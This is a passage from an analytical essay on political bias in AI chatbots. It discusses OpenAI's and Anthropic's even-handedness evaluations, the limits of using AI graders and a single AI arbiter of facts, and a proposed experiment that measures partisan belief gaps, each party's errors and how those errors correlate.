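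OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If politics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's use, as it did of Claude's in October, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still low, but it depends on the same grader and the same five faults.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI tests for certain behaviours without defining bias. OpenAI could reply that the five faults it tests for are its working definition, but they don't include being wrong. The test also leaves out web search, which strongly affects what a chatbot tells people about current events.

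Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). It tests this with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens it. An AI grader compares the two answers and checks whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

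In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. By October, it was reporting 99% for its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many pairs the new test used, which grader marked them or how uncertain the score was.

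In the site's own test of 36 pairs, a grader from another company judged two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36. A test this small can't confirm a rate of 99%, because even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

Because Claude was grading Claude, Anthropic compared its grader with GPT-5. Shen, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1*, report a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' ratings of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders could still share a bias, which their agreement would not reveal.

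These tests can detect a chatbot that helps one party more than the other, but not one that gives both parties the same wrong figure or favours existing policies regardless of who proposed them. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If a chatbot wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, the essay supporting the claim would mislead its readers.

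### One AI arbiter or many people who disagree?

Most of these measures leave one system in charge of what people hear. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that this is the wrong starting point, because the designers of an AI that filters out misinformation have to reason in a circle. They need to know that the AI is reliable to know that the claims it rejects are false, but they can't know it is reliable without already knowing that those claims are false.

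Following expert consensus doesn't fully prevent shared error. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while keeping their doubts, and their views change. The facts least likely to be revised, such as that the Sun is a star, are rarely what politicians argue about. The paper favours having many people pass expert knowledge on to the public and challenge one another's accounts, with AI as one more participant.

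This circularity is easier to avoid when official records can settle a question. County records showed that the Los Angeles ballot rumour was false, independently of any AI or fact-checker, and designers can test a model on many questions of this kind. But according to the paper, they can test only a small sample, and good results there may not carry over to other questions. This is a serious problem for questions that no official record can settle, such as what a tariff did to prices.

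Human disagreement also fails at times, as when X never displayed accurate notes about the Los Angeles rumour. The paper accepts that free speech can fail, and that teaching everyone to spot misinformation may place too great a burden on them. It includes no experiment comparing its approach with a central AI.

The evidence favours using both a single AI and competing accounts, for different questions. A single AI can usefully give everyone the same official vote counts and polling places. On disputed questions, it should direct people to the competing accounts instead of choosing one. It also needs journalists and fact-checkers to keep working, since even the best results in the study by DeVerna and colleagues depended on earlier work by PolitiFact's staff.

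Who controls the AI affects whether people trust it, even when its answers are fair. In *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude*, Urfi (2026) points out that Anthropic spends heavily to support candidates it likes while presenting its chatbot as unbiased. Governments have interests too, and Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicized Claude's neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Neither fact shows that Claude's answers are slanted, but each gives someone a reason to suspect they are.

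Companies could run their own models while reviewers from both parties choose the test questions, keep them secret until the test is over and publish the results without needing the company's permission. This would be better than government control, which would let the party in power influence what its opponents hear. Anthropic said in April that it was working with three outside organizations on a review that included political conversations, which is a step towards this kind of outside review. But no study shows that outside control of the tests would make voters trust the answers more.

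### A test that measures three things together

To compare these designs, researchers could randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to use an ordinary assistant, an assistant with one of the changes, or no AI. Everyone would answer the same factual questions before and after. For each question, call the Democrats' average answer *D*, the Republicans' average answer *R* and the true answer *T*. The researchers would then calculate:

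- the belief gap, which is the average distance between *D* and *R*
- each party's error, which is the average distance between its answer and *T*
- the correlation, across questions, between the Democrats' errors (*D* − *T*) and the Republicans' errors (*R* − *T*).

An invented example shows why they would need all three. It has four questions whose answers are percentages, and both parties move halfway towards the AI's answer.

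| Question | True answer | Democrats before | Republicans before | AI's answer | Democrats after | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The next table compares this AI with one that gives the true answer every time.

| | Before | After the inaccurate AI | After the accurate AI |
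|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief gap, in points | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Each party's average error, in points | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Correlation of the parties' errors | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both AIs halve the gap, but the inaccurate one makes each party's errors 50% larger. With it, the two parties also tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they are less likely to correct each other.

A high correlation between the parties' errors isn't always bad. If an AI removes nearly all of both parties' errors, the few that remain may be the AI's own, and both parties will share them. Researchers should therefore look at accuracy first, then use the correlation to judge how much the parties could still learn by comparing their answers.

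A real trial would need far more than four questions. Even with 50 questions, a measured correlation of 0 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.28 to 0.28. The questions should include some that each party tends to get wrong, some that both get wrong, and some that the AI gets wrong. Participants would need to hear the correct answers at the end. Comparing the results with those of the group without AI would help separate the AI's influence from the effect of questions that are hard for everyone.

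### How the choices compare

| Choice | What supports it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use curated evidence | Tested on models, but not on people's beliefs | Covers only what someone has checked, and spreads the source's mistakes |
| Separate settled, disputed and unknown claims | Mostly argued, with indirect evidence from experiments | Someone must decide what is settled, and voters may get less help |
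| Require approval from both sides | Tested in Community Notes, but not for chatbot answers | Delay, and silence on the most divisive subjects |
| Keep the substance the same and adapt the explanation | Tailored debunking tested on people, the combined rule only argued | Tailoring can hide selective evidence |
| Show several models' answers | Calculations and tests of models | Models share errors, and partisans may pick the answer they like |
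| Publish sources and instructions, and accept objections | Mostly argued, with a few cases where it exposed or corrected errors | Organized complaints and risks to privacy |
| Test for even-handedness | Companies' tests of their own models | Misses errors that favour neither party |
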